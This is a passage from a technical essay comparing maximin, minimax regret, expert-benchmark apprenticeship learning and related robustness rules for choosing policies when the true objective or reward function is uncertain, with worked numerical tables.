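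Measuring against the expert or the optimum also removes maximin's sensitivity to where we set zero, because adding 5 to every value under one objective raises the benchmark by 5 too. The choice still depends on the objectives' scales, but rescaling a feature cannot affect whether the learner can beat the expert on every feature, because it doesn't turn an improvement into a loss. Syed argues that the multiplicative-weights algorithm is particularly insensitive to the units of the rewards.

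*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that distinguishes the expert benchmark from the other two. An agent can take one of two routes, and there are two basic objectives. The expert takes the top route.

| Route | Value under w1 | Value under w2 | Worst value | Smallest improvement over expert | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (expert's) | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
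| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 | 10 |

In the apprenticeship game, the agent keeps the expert's route, the top one, because the bottom route would do worse than the expert under w1. Under maximin, the agent switches to the bottom route because its worst-case value is 90, compared with 70 for the top route. It also switches under minimax regret, because the bottom route is at most 10 short of the best route, while the top route can be 20 short. If the agent can mix the routes, it takes the top one with probability 1/3 under minimax regret but still chooses a single route under the other two rules.

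Huang and colleagues prefer the bottom route because its guarantee is better. They are right if the expert's choice is weak evidence about which objective is true. But if the expert knows the objective and picks the top route, that is a reason to think the objective is w1, and under w1 switching to the bottom route loses 10. The apprenticeship game protects against this loss however likely it is.

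Huang and colleagues instead use the expert to narrow the candidate set. They keep only the objectives under which the expert comes within *ε* of the optimum, and then apply maximin. In the example, *ε* is 25 and the expert falls 20 short under w2, so w2 stays. If *ε* were 0, only weightings with at least two thirds on w1 would remain, and under all of them the top route would be worth at least 90 and be no worse than the bottom one.

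If the expert benchmark and the optimum differ by at most *ε* under every remaining candidate, the expert's policy has a max regret of at most *ε*. As *ε* approaches 0, the apprenticeship game and minimax regret become the same rule. The three benchmarks disagree seriously only when the expert could be well short of optimal.

Narrowing the set also lets a learner act in an environment the expert has never visited. The expert's value there is unknown, so the learner can't subtract it as a benchmark, but what the expert revealed about the weights still applies if the features are the same. Huang and colleagues report that their agents avoided states with potential negative effects and imitated the expert elsewhere. This approach requires limits on the rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example of a transfer to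 a new environment in which, without limits, every policy has some reward function that fits the expert and makes the worst-case objective diverge. Huang and colleagues avoid this by keeping every weight between −1 and 1.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on a reward function estimated from people's judgments. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers all reward functions within a set distance of the estimate and minimizes the worst-case regret over them, measured against the optimum. If the policy can choose separately for each prompt and the reward uncertainty is also separate for each prompt, the maximum regret is the average of the maximum regrets on the individual prompts.

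### When the records are incomplete

Comparison with the expert is still central to imitation learning. In *Imitation Learning as Game-Solving*, Swamy, Wang and colleagues (2025) present the same game as the basis of widely used methods such as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). They compare it with behavioral cloning, which only learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. After one mistake, a cloned driver may be in a situation the expert never faced, with no data on how to recover, so the total loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Solving the game keeps the loss proportional to the number of steps. This requires the candidate set, because the learner has to know which mistakes could be serious, and the frequency of errors alone doesn't distinguish a driver who wrongly changes lanes from one who crashes.

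Swamy and colleagues add that any solution of the game lies on the Pareto frontier, so no alternative does better under one objective without doing worse under another. This can fail when solutions tie. In the driving experiment, for example, copying the fast expert solves the game, but Syed and Schapire's learner drives at the same speed with fewer collisions.

The expert benchmark requires an estimate of how often the expert visits each state, and the records may be misleading if, for example, a teacher concentrates on difficult situations. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which the data contain the expert's action in every state, once each, which is enough to know the whole policy. But GAIL and a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's game treat the states as equally common, and can return a policy that sometimes takes an action the expert never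 takes.

ROIL (Robust Offline Imitation Learning) uses only the recorded actions and ignores how often each state appears. It treats every policy that agrees with the records as one the expert might follow. From these policies, the learner chooses the one whose largest shortfall from any of them, under any candidate objective, is smallest. In the formula above, *b(r)* is now the highest value under *r* among the policies that fit the records. If the records cover every state, only the expert's policy fits, and *b(r)* is the expert's value. If there are no records, every policy fits, and the rule is minimax regret. If the records cover only some states, the benchmark lies between these two extremes.

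Ignoring the frequencies can also discard useful evidence. In another of Doko and colleagues' examples, the choice of first action determines whether the agent reaches a good state or a bad one, and all the records come from the good state. A method that matches frequencies can infer that the expert goes to the good state. ROIL has no record of the first action, so it chooses each option half the time. When the records reflect the expert's usual behavior, a designer can fix this by allowing only policies whose feature totals are close to those in the data.

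Doko and colleagues tested ROIL on a 40-by-40 grid with randomly drawn rewards and up to 10,000 records. The linear-programming method did very well when the records followed the expert's own path, but more data did not necessarily help it when random actions determined which states appeared. ROIL did well in both cases. It was quite conservative with few records, but removing candidate objectives under which the expert would do badly reduced this and improved its results significantly.

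Unlike the 2007 game, ROIL allows negative weights, so it loses the advantage of having the designer specify whether more or less of each feature is better. With complete records, it returns the expert's policy however bad it is, so it would learn to hit cars if the records came from the bad driver.

### Experts who are mistaken or still learning

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, let the designer correct an expert with a rough guess at the objective. In the apprenticeship game, the adversary's best choice is the objective under which the expert is closest to optimal. Junca and Leiva add a penalty for objectives far from the designer's guess. Without the penalty, their problem reduces to the original game.

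Junca and Leiva test this on a shop that can hold 15 units. Ordering a unit costs 3, storing it costs 0.5 and selling it brings in 15, so the best policy is to restock to 14 units. The expert acts as if ordering cost 5 and storage cost 8, and so keeps too little stock. The designer guesses 4 for ordering, 2 for storage and 14 for the sale price. The learned policy matches the best one except at the five highest stock levels, where it still orders one or two units. The designer's guesses for both costs were closer to the truth than the expert's beliefs, and worse guesses could mislead the learner. Junca and Leiva leave open how strong the penalty should be.

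They also object to the assumption that the designer knows the features. Choosing features takes work, and it may be impractical when there is no obvious short list. To represent every cost function with entries between −1 and 1 as a weighted average of fixed cost functions, a designer would need 2^n fixed functions, where n is the number of state-action pairs.

All these methods treat the expert as having a settled way of acting. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning what to do, such as a person trying out film genres. They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner's average shortfall from the best behavior goes to zero over time. Regret here is the total shortfall over time under the one true reward function, with no worst case over candidates. A Boltzmann learner chooses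 actions with higher estimated rewards more often but never stops trying the others, and its estimates converge to the true rewards.

An observer can do almost as well as a no-regret learner by repeating the learner's previous action. When there is one state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this adds at most 1 to the learner's total shortfall. But the observer may learn nothing about the other actions. If the learner always takes the first action, that action may be the only good one, or all the actions may be equally good. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated rewards can grow in proportion to time, whatever method the observer uses. A Boltzmann learner reveals more, because how often it takes each action indicates how good that action is. The average error then goes to zero if the learner improves fast enough and keeps trying every action.

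In the apprenticeship game, the expert's early mistakes mainly lower the benchmark, and the guarantee still holds relative to the average of the recorded behavior. Mistakes can do more damage when the designer uses the expert's behavior to narrow the set of candidate objectives. If the designer assumes that a beginner is nearly optimal, the beginner's mistakes may rule out the true objective, and planning for the worst case among the remaining candidates doesn't protect against that.

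## When does minimax regret act where maximin does not?

Minimax regret compares a policy with the best one for each candidate objective, so it needs no expert to fall back on. As Regan and Boutilier explain, a low value counts against a policy only if another policy does better under the same reward function. The regret of standing by equals the gains it gives up. In the example from Dennis and colleagues, the option worth 100 or −1 can fall at most 1 short of the best choice, while the option always worth 0 can fall 100 short.

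In the three-option table, r3 is enough to make maximin recommend standing by, even with mixed policies. It doesn't change the minimax-regret choice, because each plan is worth only 1 less than standing by under r3, and Plan A's largest regret, 7, comes from r2. Plan A's loss under r3 could grow to almost 10 before minimax regret switched to standing by. An objective that makes every option worth −5, which made all the options tie under maximin, adds only zeros to the regret table and so doesn't affect the minimax-regret choice.

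The same thing happens in machine learning when data come from sources of different quality. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs a case with one noiseless source, one noisy source and two prediction functions. No function can avoid the errors caused by noise, but a rule that minimizes the worst-case error still tends to focus on the noisy source. The function this rule picks can be 0.21 worse than the best one for a source, compared with 0.03 for the minimax-regret choice.

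### What the guarantee covers

No policy can beat the chosen one by more than the chosen policy's max regret, *d*. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) calls such a choice uniformly near-optimal when *d* is small. The bound also holds on average under any prior, because if every shortfall is at most *d*, so is their average. In the three-option table, Plan A's average shortfall against any other option is at most 7, whatever the prior.

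This guarantee does not limit how low the policy's value can be. If every option is worth −1,000 under the true objective, they all have zero regret. The policy may also leave room for improvement under the other objectives. Suppose one policy has regrets of 7 and 7 under two objectives, and another has regrets of 7 and 0. The second is better, but minimax regret ranks them equally. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that an agent trained on this rule may therefore stop improving in environments where it could still do better.

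### When success and failure are far apart

Dennis and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds whenever success is possible. They state the result for environments, but the proof uses only the table of values, so it also applies to candidate objectives on a common scale.

- Every achievable value counts as either a success or a failure, and every success is higher than every failure.
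- The gap between the lowest success and the highest failure is larger than the spread among successes and the spread among failures.
- Some policy succeeds under every objective for which success is possible.

Let *C* be the gap. The policy in the last condition always has a regret below *C*, because it succeeds whenever success is possible, and it differs from the best policy by less than *C* whether both succeed or both fail. A policy that fails where success is possible has a regret of at least *C*, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret.

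In both counterexamples, values from 75 to 100 are successes and values from −1 to 0 are failures. In one, the option worth 100 or −1 succeeds in the only case where success is possible, but maximin picks the option that is always worth 0. The other concerns a designer who treats all environments as equally likely and maximizes the average.

| Option | Values in five cases | Average | Max regret |
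|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 75 in every case | 75 | 25 |
| Five risky options | 0 in one case (different for each option), 100 in the other four | 80 each | 100 each |

The designer takes a risky option, while minimax regret picks the safe one. No prior would lead the designer to the safe option, because the five risky options average 80 in every case, so under any prior at least one of them has an expected value of 80 or more. Whether the designer's choice is a mistake depends on what the numbers mean. If only success matters, the designer should score success as 1 and failure as 0, and the safe option is then better, with 1 against 0.8. If 100 is a third better than 75, the risk of getting nothing may be worth taking.

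The theorem does not extend to mixed policies, because the expected value of a random draw can lie between success and failure, which violates the first condition. For example, drawing one of the five risky options at random has an expected value of 80 in every case. Its regret is therefore 20, lower than the safe option's 25, so minimax regret prefers the draw even though it fails one time in five.

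Maximin can also avoid failure where minimax regret doesn't. If some policy succeeds in every case, maximin picks such a policy, however widely the successes vary, because any success is better than any failure. Suppose values of 10 or more are successes. One option is worth 10 in both of two cases, and the other is worth 100 in the first and 0 in the second. Minimax regret picks the option that can fail, because it falls at most 10 short of the best option in a case, while the reliable one can fall 90 short. The theorem doesn't apply here because the successes are spread over 90 points and the gap between success and failure is only 10.

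With candidate objectives, the last condition may be the hardest to meet. If two objectives require incompatible plans, as r1 and r2 do in the three-option table, no single policy succeeds under both.

### When the two rules agree

Suppose the best achievable value is the same number, *M*, under every candidate objective. Then

> max regret of *f* = max over *r* of ( *M* − *r · f* ) = *M* − [ min over *r* of *r · f* ]

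The policy with the highest worst-case value therefore also has the smallest maximum regret. *Econometrics For Decision Making* singles out this case because people sometimes confuse the two rules, which generally differ.

If the best achievable values are unequal but differ by at most *x*, the rules may pick different policies, but the maximin policy's max regret is at most *x* above the minimum. In the example with 100 and −1, the best values are 100 and 0, so *x* is 100, and the maximin policy's max regret is 99 above the minimum.

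### When minimax regret also stands by

Minimax regret still recommends inaction when a plan could lose more than it could gain. Suppose a plan is worth 10 under one objective and −50 under another, and inaction is worth 0 under both. The plan has a maximum regret of 50 and inaction has one of 10, so a designer who must choose one outright chooses inaction. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a general rule for treatments whose effects have known bounds. If the choice is simply whether to treat, minimax regret recommends treating when the upper and lower bounds add up to more than zero. In this example, the bounds are 10 and −50, which add up to −40.

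Manski compares two treatments, each with its own bounds. Maximin picks the one with the higher lower bound, while minimax regret compares each treatment's possible advantage over the other, which amounts to picking the one with the higher midpoint.

Minimax regret can reject a popular change. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, a planner using minimax regret adopts the new policy if the share of voters in favor is larger than average welfare under the status quo, measured from 0 to 1. If everyone is at 0.5, a simple majority is enough. If everyone is at 0.9 and 80 percent vote for the change, average welfare under the new policy could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98. The maximum regret is 0.18 for adopting the policy and 0.08 for keeping the status quo, so the planner keeps the status quo.

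Minimax regret can recommend inaction even when each plan has more to gain than to lose. Suppose there are two plans, and each gains 10 under a different objective and loses 6 under the other. Choosing the wrong plan has a regret of 16, because it loses 6 and misses a gain of 10, while doing nothing has a regret of only 10. If the designer can use mixed policies, tossing a coin between the plans lowers the maximum expected regret to 8, so minimax regret recommends acting.

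Minimax regret can still select inaction when policies can be mixed. If each plan loses 50 instead of 6, for example, any chance of choosing a plan raises the max regret above 10, so the rule selects inaction with certainty. More generally, suppose there is a finite list of candidates, inaction is worth 0 under all of them, and policies can be mixed. Inaction then minimizes max regret exactly when some weighted average of the candidates makes inaction optimal and puts weight only on those under which the most could be gained, which are also those under which inaction has its largest regret. Maximin's condition is the same, except that the weight can be on any candidates.

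So under these assumptions, whenever minimax regret recommends inaction, maximin can guarantee no more than inaction does. But minimax regret can still recommend acting in some cases where maximin can do no better than inaction. In the three-option table, the most that any option can gain is 10, under r1. For minimax regret to recommend inaction, all the weight would have to go on r1, where Plan A is better than inaction. This supports the claim that minimax regret is less prone to paralysis, but only if inaction is worth the same under every candidate objective. If inaction is worth 100 under one objective and −1 under another, and the only plan is worth 0 under both, maximin chooses the plan and minimax regret chooses inaction.

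### Does minimax regret use the evidence?

In the example from Montiel Olea and colleagues, a policy maker has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries. Under minimax regret the decision depends on these estimates, while under maximin it does not. If the largest possible difference between the effect at home and the effect in the most similar country is less than about 1.25 standard errors of that country's estimate, the policy maker adopts the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. If the difference can be larger, infinitely many rules are optimal, and they can lead to different actions on the same data. Under one of these rules, the policy maker uses only the estimate from the most similar country, adopts the policy fully if that estimate is clearly positive, and applies it to part of the population if the estimate is close to zero.

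Minimax regret also ignores the data in some problems. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) gives weak conditions under which doing nothing is the only minimax-regret choice and the only choice that minimizes the worst-case loss. Doing nothing has the same loss whatever the truth is, because it doesn't use the data. The paper calls it "arguably too cautious" and treats it as a benchmark for other rules.

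Savage argued that only maximin was so pessimistic that it could ignore extensive evidence. Parmigiani's *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (1992) disputed this with an example in which minimax regret has the problem and maximin does not. A table with two plans and four objectives can illustrate the difference.

| Value | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | −10 | 200 | 100 |
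| Plan B | −10 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Suppose the designer can pay to learn whether the true objective is r1, r2, or either r3 or r4. Under maximin, the answer is worth paying for because it raises the guaranteed value from −10 to 0. Under minimax regret, it is worth nothing because the designer still can't tell r3 from r4, so the maximum regret stays at 100.

Sadler's *Minimax and the Value of Information* (2012) replied that minimax regret is more resilient than this suggests. In some problems, no experiment has any value under maximin, while under minimax regret one can always devise a hypothetical experiment worth paying for. He adds that people who maximize expected value would also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. Montiel Olea and colleagues conclude from later results that the concern is greater for maximin in realistic problems. That seems fair, though Parmigiani's example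 refutes Savage's stronger claim.

### Acting more and doing better

A policy that acts more does not necessarily have a higher expected value. Suppose the only candidates are a reward function *r* and its negative, and policies can achieve any value from −2 to 10 under *r*. A policy worth *v* under *r* is worth −*v* under the negative, so maximin picks *v* = 0. The best achievable value is 10 under *r* and 2 under its negative, so the regrets are 10 − *v* and 2 + *v*. Minimax regret picks *v* = 4, the midpoint of the range, where both regrets equal 6.

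Minimax regret favors *r* here only because the available policies can achieve more under *r* than under its negative. If the two are equally likely, every policy has an expected value of 0 and an expected regret of 6. Choosing the midpoint makes the two regrets equal but does not reduce their average.

With other probabilities, either rule can do better. The minimax-regret policy has an expected value of 1.6 if the probability of *r* is 70 percent and −1.6 if it is 30 percent, while the maximin policy has an expected value of 0 in both cases. A designer who trusted these probabilities would follow neither rule, because the policy at the top of the range has an expected value of 4 at 70 percent, and the one at the bottom has an expected value of 0.8 at 30 percent.

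*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* also includes a case that favors maximin. After adding a third prediction function, the paper describes the one with the lowest worst-case error as arguably the right choice, although minimax regret picks a different one. A large error can do serious harm even if no function could have avoided most of that error.

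## Which candidate objectives decide a minimax-regret choice?

Maximin depends on how low the values under an objective are, and minimax regret depends on how far apart they are. Two changes to the three-option table show these effects separately. Each cell lists the numbers for Stand by, Plan A and Plan B, in that order.

| Change | Worst values | Maximin picks | Max regrets | Minimax regret picks |
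|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, −1, −2 | Stand by | 10, 7, 12 | Plan A |
| Subtract 100 from every value under r1 | −100, −90, −102 | Plan A | 10, 7, 12 | Plan A |
| Multiply every value under r2 by 10 | 0, −10, −2 | Stand by | 60, 70, 12 | Plan B |

Subtracting 100 makes r1 the worst case for every option, so maximin picks whatever is best under r1. The regrets stay the same because the best value under r1 also falls by 100. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call this property "bonus invariance". Maximin violates this condition, which says that a bonus or penalty people receive whatever they choose should not affect their choice.

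Planners face such penalties in practice. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, consider how much electricity generating capacity Britain should build when nobody knows whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. The switch would require expensive hydrogen infrastructure, whose cost doesn't depend on how many power stations are built. If planners minimized the highest total cost, the infrastructure cost would still affect how many power stations they chose to build, and such costs are often hard to estimate.

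For reward functions, the zero point is often a convention. An analyst who infers rewards from behavior has to choose among many reward functions that fit equally well. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several ways to choose, such as giving one action a reward of zero in every state or making the rewards in each state add up to zero. If the environment stays the same, switching between equally good fits of this kind shifts every policy's value by the same amount. Two analysts with the same evidence could therefore get different answers from maximin but would calculate the same regrets. Similarly, some methods for training language models compare each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) develops a regret-based method that doesn't need such a reference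 point.

Minimax regret is sensitive to how the candidate objectives are scaled, as the last row of the table shows. Multiplying r2 by a factor between 10/7 and 2 would even make minimax regret recommend standing by. Maximin recommends standing by for any positive factor, because multiplying by a positive number cannot turn a loss into a gain.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, examine what justifies comparisons across states. In their example, one act yields 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one, and another yields 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second act because its worst payoff is 1 rather than 0. If every possible payoff in the bad state is below every possible payoff in the good state, the good state never affects maximin's choice. Minimax regret picks the first act because it falls at most 1 short of the best payoff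 available in each state, while the second can fall 10 short.

Although minimax regret subtracts payoffs only within a state, Puppe and Schlag show that the usual axioms for the rule single it out only if the payoff ranges of the states overlap. If all the payoffs in some states are higher than all those in the others, a rule that ignores either group also satisfies the axioms. The axioms therefore can't replace a common scale for candidate objectives. If the objectives come from different people, someone who expresses the same preferences in larger numbers has more influence on the choice.

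### How one objective can take control

Minimax regret picks an option if it beats all the others by at least *c* under some objective and its regret under every other objective is less than *c*, because every alternative then has a maximum regret of at least *c*. For example, it picks Plan B when r2 is multiplied by 10, because Plan B then beats the next-best option by 60 under r2 and has a regret of at most 12 under the other objectives.

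This condition doesn't depend on the objective's probability. Suppose we add an objective r4 to the original table, under which Plan B is worth 1,000 and the other two options are worth 0. Stand by and Plan A now each have a maximum regret of 1,000, so minimax regret picks Plan B. It would do so if Plan B were worth anything above 12 under r4. A designer may think r4 has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so that it adds only 0.001 to Plan B's expected value, but the rule doesn't use that probability. Allowing mixed policies changes little, since the best mixture still takes Plan B almost 99 percent of the time.

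r4 does not affect the maximin choice, because no plan is worth less than 0 under r4. Maximin works poorly when every plan makes a loss under one of the objectives, as with r3.

Minimax regret looks better than maximin utility when no objective has unusually high stakes. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios. They drew all six costs at random from the same range, 0 to 1, so neither scenario tended to have higher stakes than the other. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 when they minimized the highest cost.

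Most candidate objectives may have no influence on the choice. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a planner sets *n* continuously variable quantities, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the choice, provided that the solution is unique and the cost functions are suitably shaped. The other scenarios could be removed without changing it. Regret has a suitable shape when policies can be mixed. In that case, if a policy's value depends on its totals for *k* features, at most *k* + 1 candidate objectives determine which totals minimax regret selects, again assuming a unique solution.

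Their main example is the 2015 recommendation for how much generating capacity Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20. The system operator, National Grid, considered five main scenarios and 14 minor ones, such as a more severe winter. It valued unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. Because there was only one quantity to choose, two scenarios were enough to determine the answer. These were minor scenarios at opposite extremes, and alone they gave the same 47.8 gigawatts as all 19 together. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts expressed concern about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax regret largely replaces the difficulty of assigning probabilities with the difficulty of choosing the extreme scenarios.

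This limit does not apply to all-or-nothing choices. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects and five scenarios in which minimax regret selects none of the projects. If any one scenario is removed, it selects at least one, and which projects it selects depends on the scenario removed.

### Accepting a possible loss of 900

Minimax regret can also select an option that risks a very large loss. Suppose acting is worth 1,000 under one objective and −900 under another, and inaction is worth 0 under both. The maximum regret is 900 for acting and 1,000 for inaction, so minimax regret selects acting.

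| Option | Value under the favorable objective | Value under the unfavorable objective | Worst value | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1,000 | −900 | −900 | 900 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the designer must pick one option outright, they act under minimax regret and do nothing under maximin. With only two options and two objectives, minimax regret gives the same choice as treating the objectives as equally likely. But if the favorable objective has a 1 percent chance of being right, acting has an expected value of −881.

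With more objectives, minimax regret no longer resembles assigning equal probabilities. Suppose there are ten candidate objectives, and acting is worth 1,000 under one of them and −900 under each of the other nine. With equal probabilities, acting has an expected value of −710. Its maximum regret is still 900, so acting is still the minimax-regret choice.

One defense of the rule is that a missed gain of 1,000 matters as much as a loss of 1,000, if the numbers correctly express how much the outcomes matter. Refusing the gamble would then need some other justification, such as doubts about the favorable objective. But the numbers may not capture everything about a loss, especially an irreversible one.

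*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects to measuring performance only against the optimum, because this cannot distinguish beneficial results from harmful ones. For example, a policy has a regret of 900 if it earns 100 when 1,000 was possible, and also if it loses 900 when doing nothing would have lost nothing. Only in the first case are people better off than they would have been without the policy. Minimax regret treats the two cases alike, and it must do so if adding a constant to an objective's values is to make no difference to the choice.

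### Excluding implausible objectives

The simplest remedy is to remove r4, or any other objective that nobody takes seriously, before applying the rule. The rule then gives no protection if a removed objective is true. Removal also requires a plausibility cut-off, so a small difference in plausibility can decide whether an objective has full influence or none.

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a cut-off of this kind for hypotheses about facts. After each observation, their method compares how probable the observation was under each hypothesis and drops any hypothesis that does too badly compared with the best. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2018) call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest reducing a hypothesis's influence gradually instead.

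### Weighting regret by plausibility

In Halpern and Leung's rule, each hypothesis has a weight between 0 and 1, and the most plausible has a weight of 1. For candidate objectives with weights *w(r)*, the rule picks the policy with the smallest

> max weighted regret of *f* = max over *r* of [ *w(r)* × regret of *f* under *r* ]

If all the weights are 1, the rule is ordinary minimax regret. If only one objective has a positive weight, it maximizes value under that objective.

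In their example, a robot falls down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall breaks one cupcake if the stairs are ten feet high and ten if they are fifteen feet high. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or check the box before deciding, which carries a penalty.

| Option | One broken | Ten broken | Max regret | Max weighted regret after the report |
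|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | about 3,850 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

At first both hypotheses have a weight of 1, and the robot checks the box. Then a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are good. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. Dividing both by 0.9 gives weights of 1 and about 0.39, and the robot now continues. Under ordinary minimax regret, the robot would still check, because the report doesn't rule out ten broken cupcakes. With a cut-off, its choice would depend on the threshold, since a threshold of 0.4 would eliminate the ten-broken hypothesis and one of 0.35 would keep it.

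A designer could weight candidate objectives in the same way, using a person's answers or behavior as evidence. The designer would need a model of how often people make mistakes to estimate how probable an answer is under each objective. Halpern and Leung also warn that updating the weights this way is appropriate only if the process that produces the observations is stable. For objectives, this means that the person's preferences should not change between questions.

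In the case with 1,000 and −900, inaction becomes the choice once the weight on the favorable objective falls below 0.9, if the other weight stays at 1. In the three-option table with r2 multiplied by 10, a weight of 0.1 on r2 cancels the multiplication and restores Plan A as the choice. The rule depends only on the product of weight and scale, so getting an objective's scale wrong by a factor of 10 has the same effect as getting its weight wrong by that factor.

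Weighting also weakens the guarantee. If the max weighted regret is *d*, a policy can fall up to 10*d* short under an objective with a weight of one tenth. And because the rule takes a maximum, it does not add up the plausibility of objectives that agree. Suppose the favorable objective among the ten above has a weight of 1 and the nine unfavorable ones have a weight of 0.5 each. Acting has a max weighted regret of 450 and inaction has one of 1,000, so the rule selects acting. If we rescaled the weights to add up to 1 and treated them as probabilities, acting would have an expected value of about −555.

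Anderson and Zachary suggest a remedy for designers who can say which of two scenarios is likelier but cannot assign probabilities. The designer groups extreme scenarios around more central ones and requires that no extreme scenario be more probable than its central one. The rule then minimizes the highest expected regret across all probabilities that meet these conditions. In the case with 1,000 and −900, suppose the designer will say only that the favorable objective is no likelier than the other. Inaction then has an expected regret of at most 500, while acting can have one as high as 900, so the rule selects inaction. The 500 limit applies only to expected regret under the permitted probabilities, and inaction still has a regret of 1,000 if the favorable objective is true.

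### Limiting the scale

A designer who distrusts the sizes of the numbers can limit them. If every reward is between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no policy can have a regret above 20 under any candidate. The designer can also limit values directly. If Plan B's value under r4 is capped at 10, Plan B no longer wins, but r4 still raises Plan A's max regret from 7 to 10, which ties Plan A with standing by. Limits also remove large differences that are real. With a lower limit of −10, a loss of 900 counts the same as a loss of 10.

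One can also rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which subtracts the objective's lowest value and divides by its range. The subtraction has no effect on regret, so the procedure just divides each regret by the objective's range. Multiplying an objective's values by a positive constant then doesn't change the choice. But an option that is worst under even one objective has a rescaled max regret of 1, however little is at stake under that objective. In the three-option table, Plan A is worst under r2 and Plan B is worst under r1. Standing by is never worst and has a rescaled max regret of 6/7, so minimax regret now selects it. Rescaling is reasonable if the original units meant nothing. If the values came from one person's answers in fixed units, rescaling discards information about how much each decision matters.

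### Adding a floor

None of these adjustments directly limits how much a policy can lose. To set a limit, a designer can choose the policy with the smallest max regret among those whose worst-case value is at least some floor. In the case with 1,000 and −900, a floor of −100 means the designer must choose inaction, which raises the max regret from 900 to 1,000. If mixed policies are allowed and the floor applies to expected value, the designer acts with probability 1/9. This can still lead to the loss of 900, so a designer who wants to rule that out has to apply the floor to every policy in the mixture.

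A floor makes the choice depend on the zero point again. If we subtract 100 from every value under r1 in the three-option table, no option can meet a floor of −50, although the differences between the options are the same. The designer can avoid this by measuring losses from a baseline under each objective. Marklund and colleagues propose using the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, which they call the baseline value. This can include improvements that people might make without the agent.

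How far below the baseline a policy may fall is a separate decision. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot, without causing a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues therefore add another reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the expected value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, one such course of events fills the world with randomly chosen blocks at every step, so nothing remains of the city the players have built. Performance that loses a fraction *η* of the difference between the baseline and orthogonal values is *η*-catastrophic. In their small grid example, the two values are about 7.8 and 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is at least 0.5-catastrophic.

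Marklund and colleagues average over the designer's uncertainty about the reward function, so their definition needs a prior. A designer without one could extend the idea by calculating both values separately for each candidate and setting the floor at a chosen fraction of the difference. The chosen fraction can change the decision. A floor at the baseline allows only policies no worse than inaction under every objective, which leaves only standing by in the original three-option table. A floor 1 below the baseline also allows Plan A, which minimax regret then picks.

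A floor doesn't limit the influence of objectives that assign implausibly large gains. Minimax regret chooses Plan B because of its value of 1,000 under r4, and Plan B never loses more than 2. If the floor allows a loss of 2, r4 still determines the choice.

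## Do absolute, deviation and relative robustness pick the same option?

A shortfall of 6 matters more when the best achievable value is 10 than when it is 100. Maximin and minimax regret don't account for this, but a designer can by dividing each regret by the best achievable value. In *Robust Discrete Optimization* (1997), Kouvelis and Yu present this rule alongside the two older ones, for planners who don't know which scenario they will face. They call maximin absolute robustness and minimax regret deviation robustness. Relative robustness means choosing the option whose largest regret, as a share of the best achievable value, is smallest. Their scenarios are usually facts about demand or prices, but the definitions also work for candidate objectives.

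Planners often work with costs, which change the form of the relative rule. In the table, for a given *r*, *V(r)* is the best achievable value, *c(f, r)* is the cost of option *f*, and *C(r)* is the lowest achievable cost. The cost versions follow *Min-max and min-max regret versions of combinatorial optimization problems* (Aissi, Bazgan and Vanderpooten, 2009).

| Criterion | With values, choose the | With costs, choose the |
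|---|---|---|
| Absolute | highest min over *r* of *r · f* | lowest max over *r* of *c(f, r)* |
| Deviation | lowest max over *r* of [ *V(r)* − *r · f* ] | lowest max over *r* of [ *c(f, r)* − *C(r)* ] |
| Relative | lowest max over *r* of [ *V(r)* − *r · f* ] / *V(r)* | lowest max over *r* of [ *c(f, r)* − *C(r)* ] / *C(r)* |

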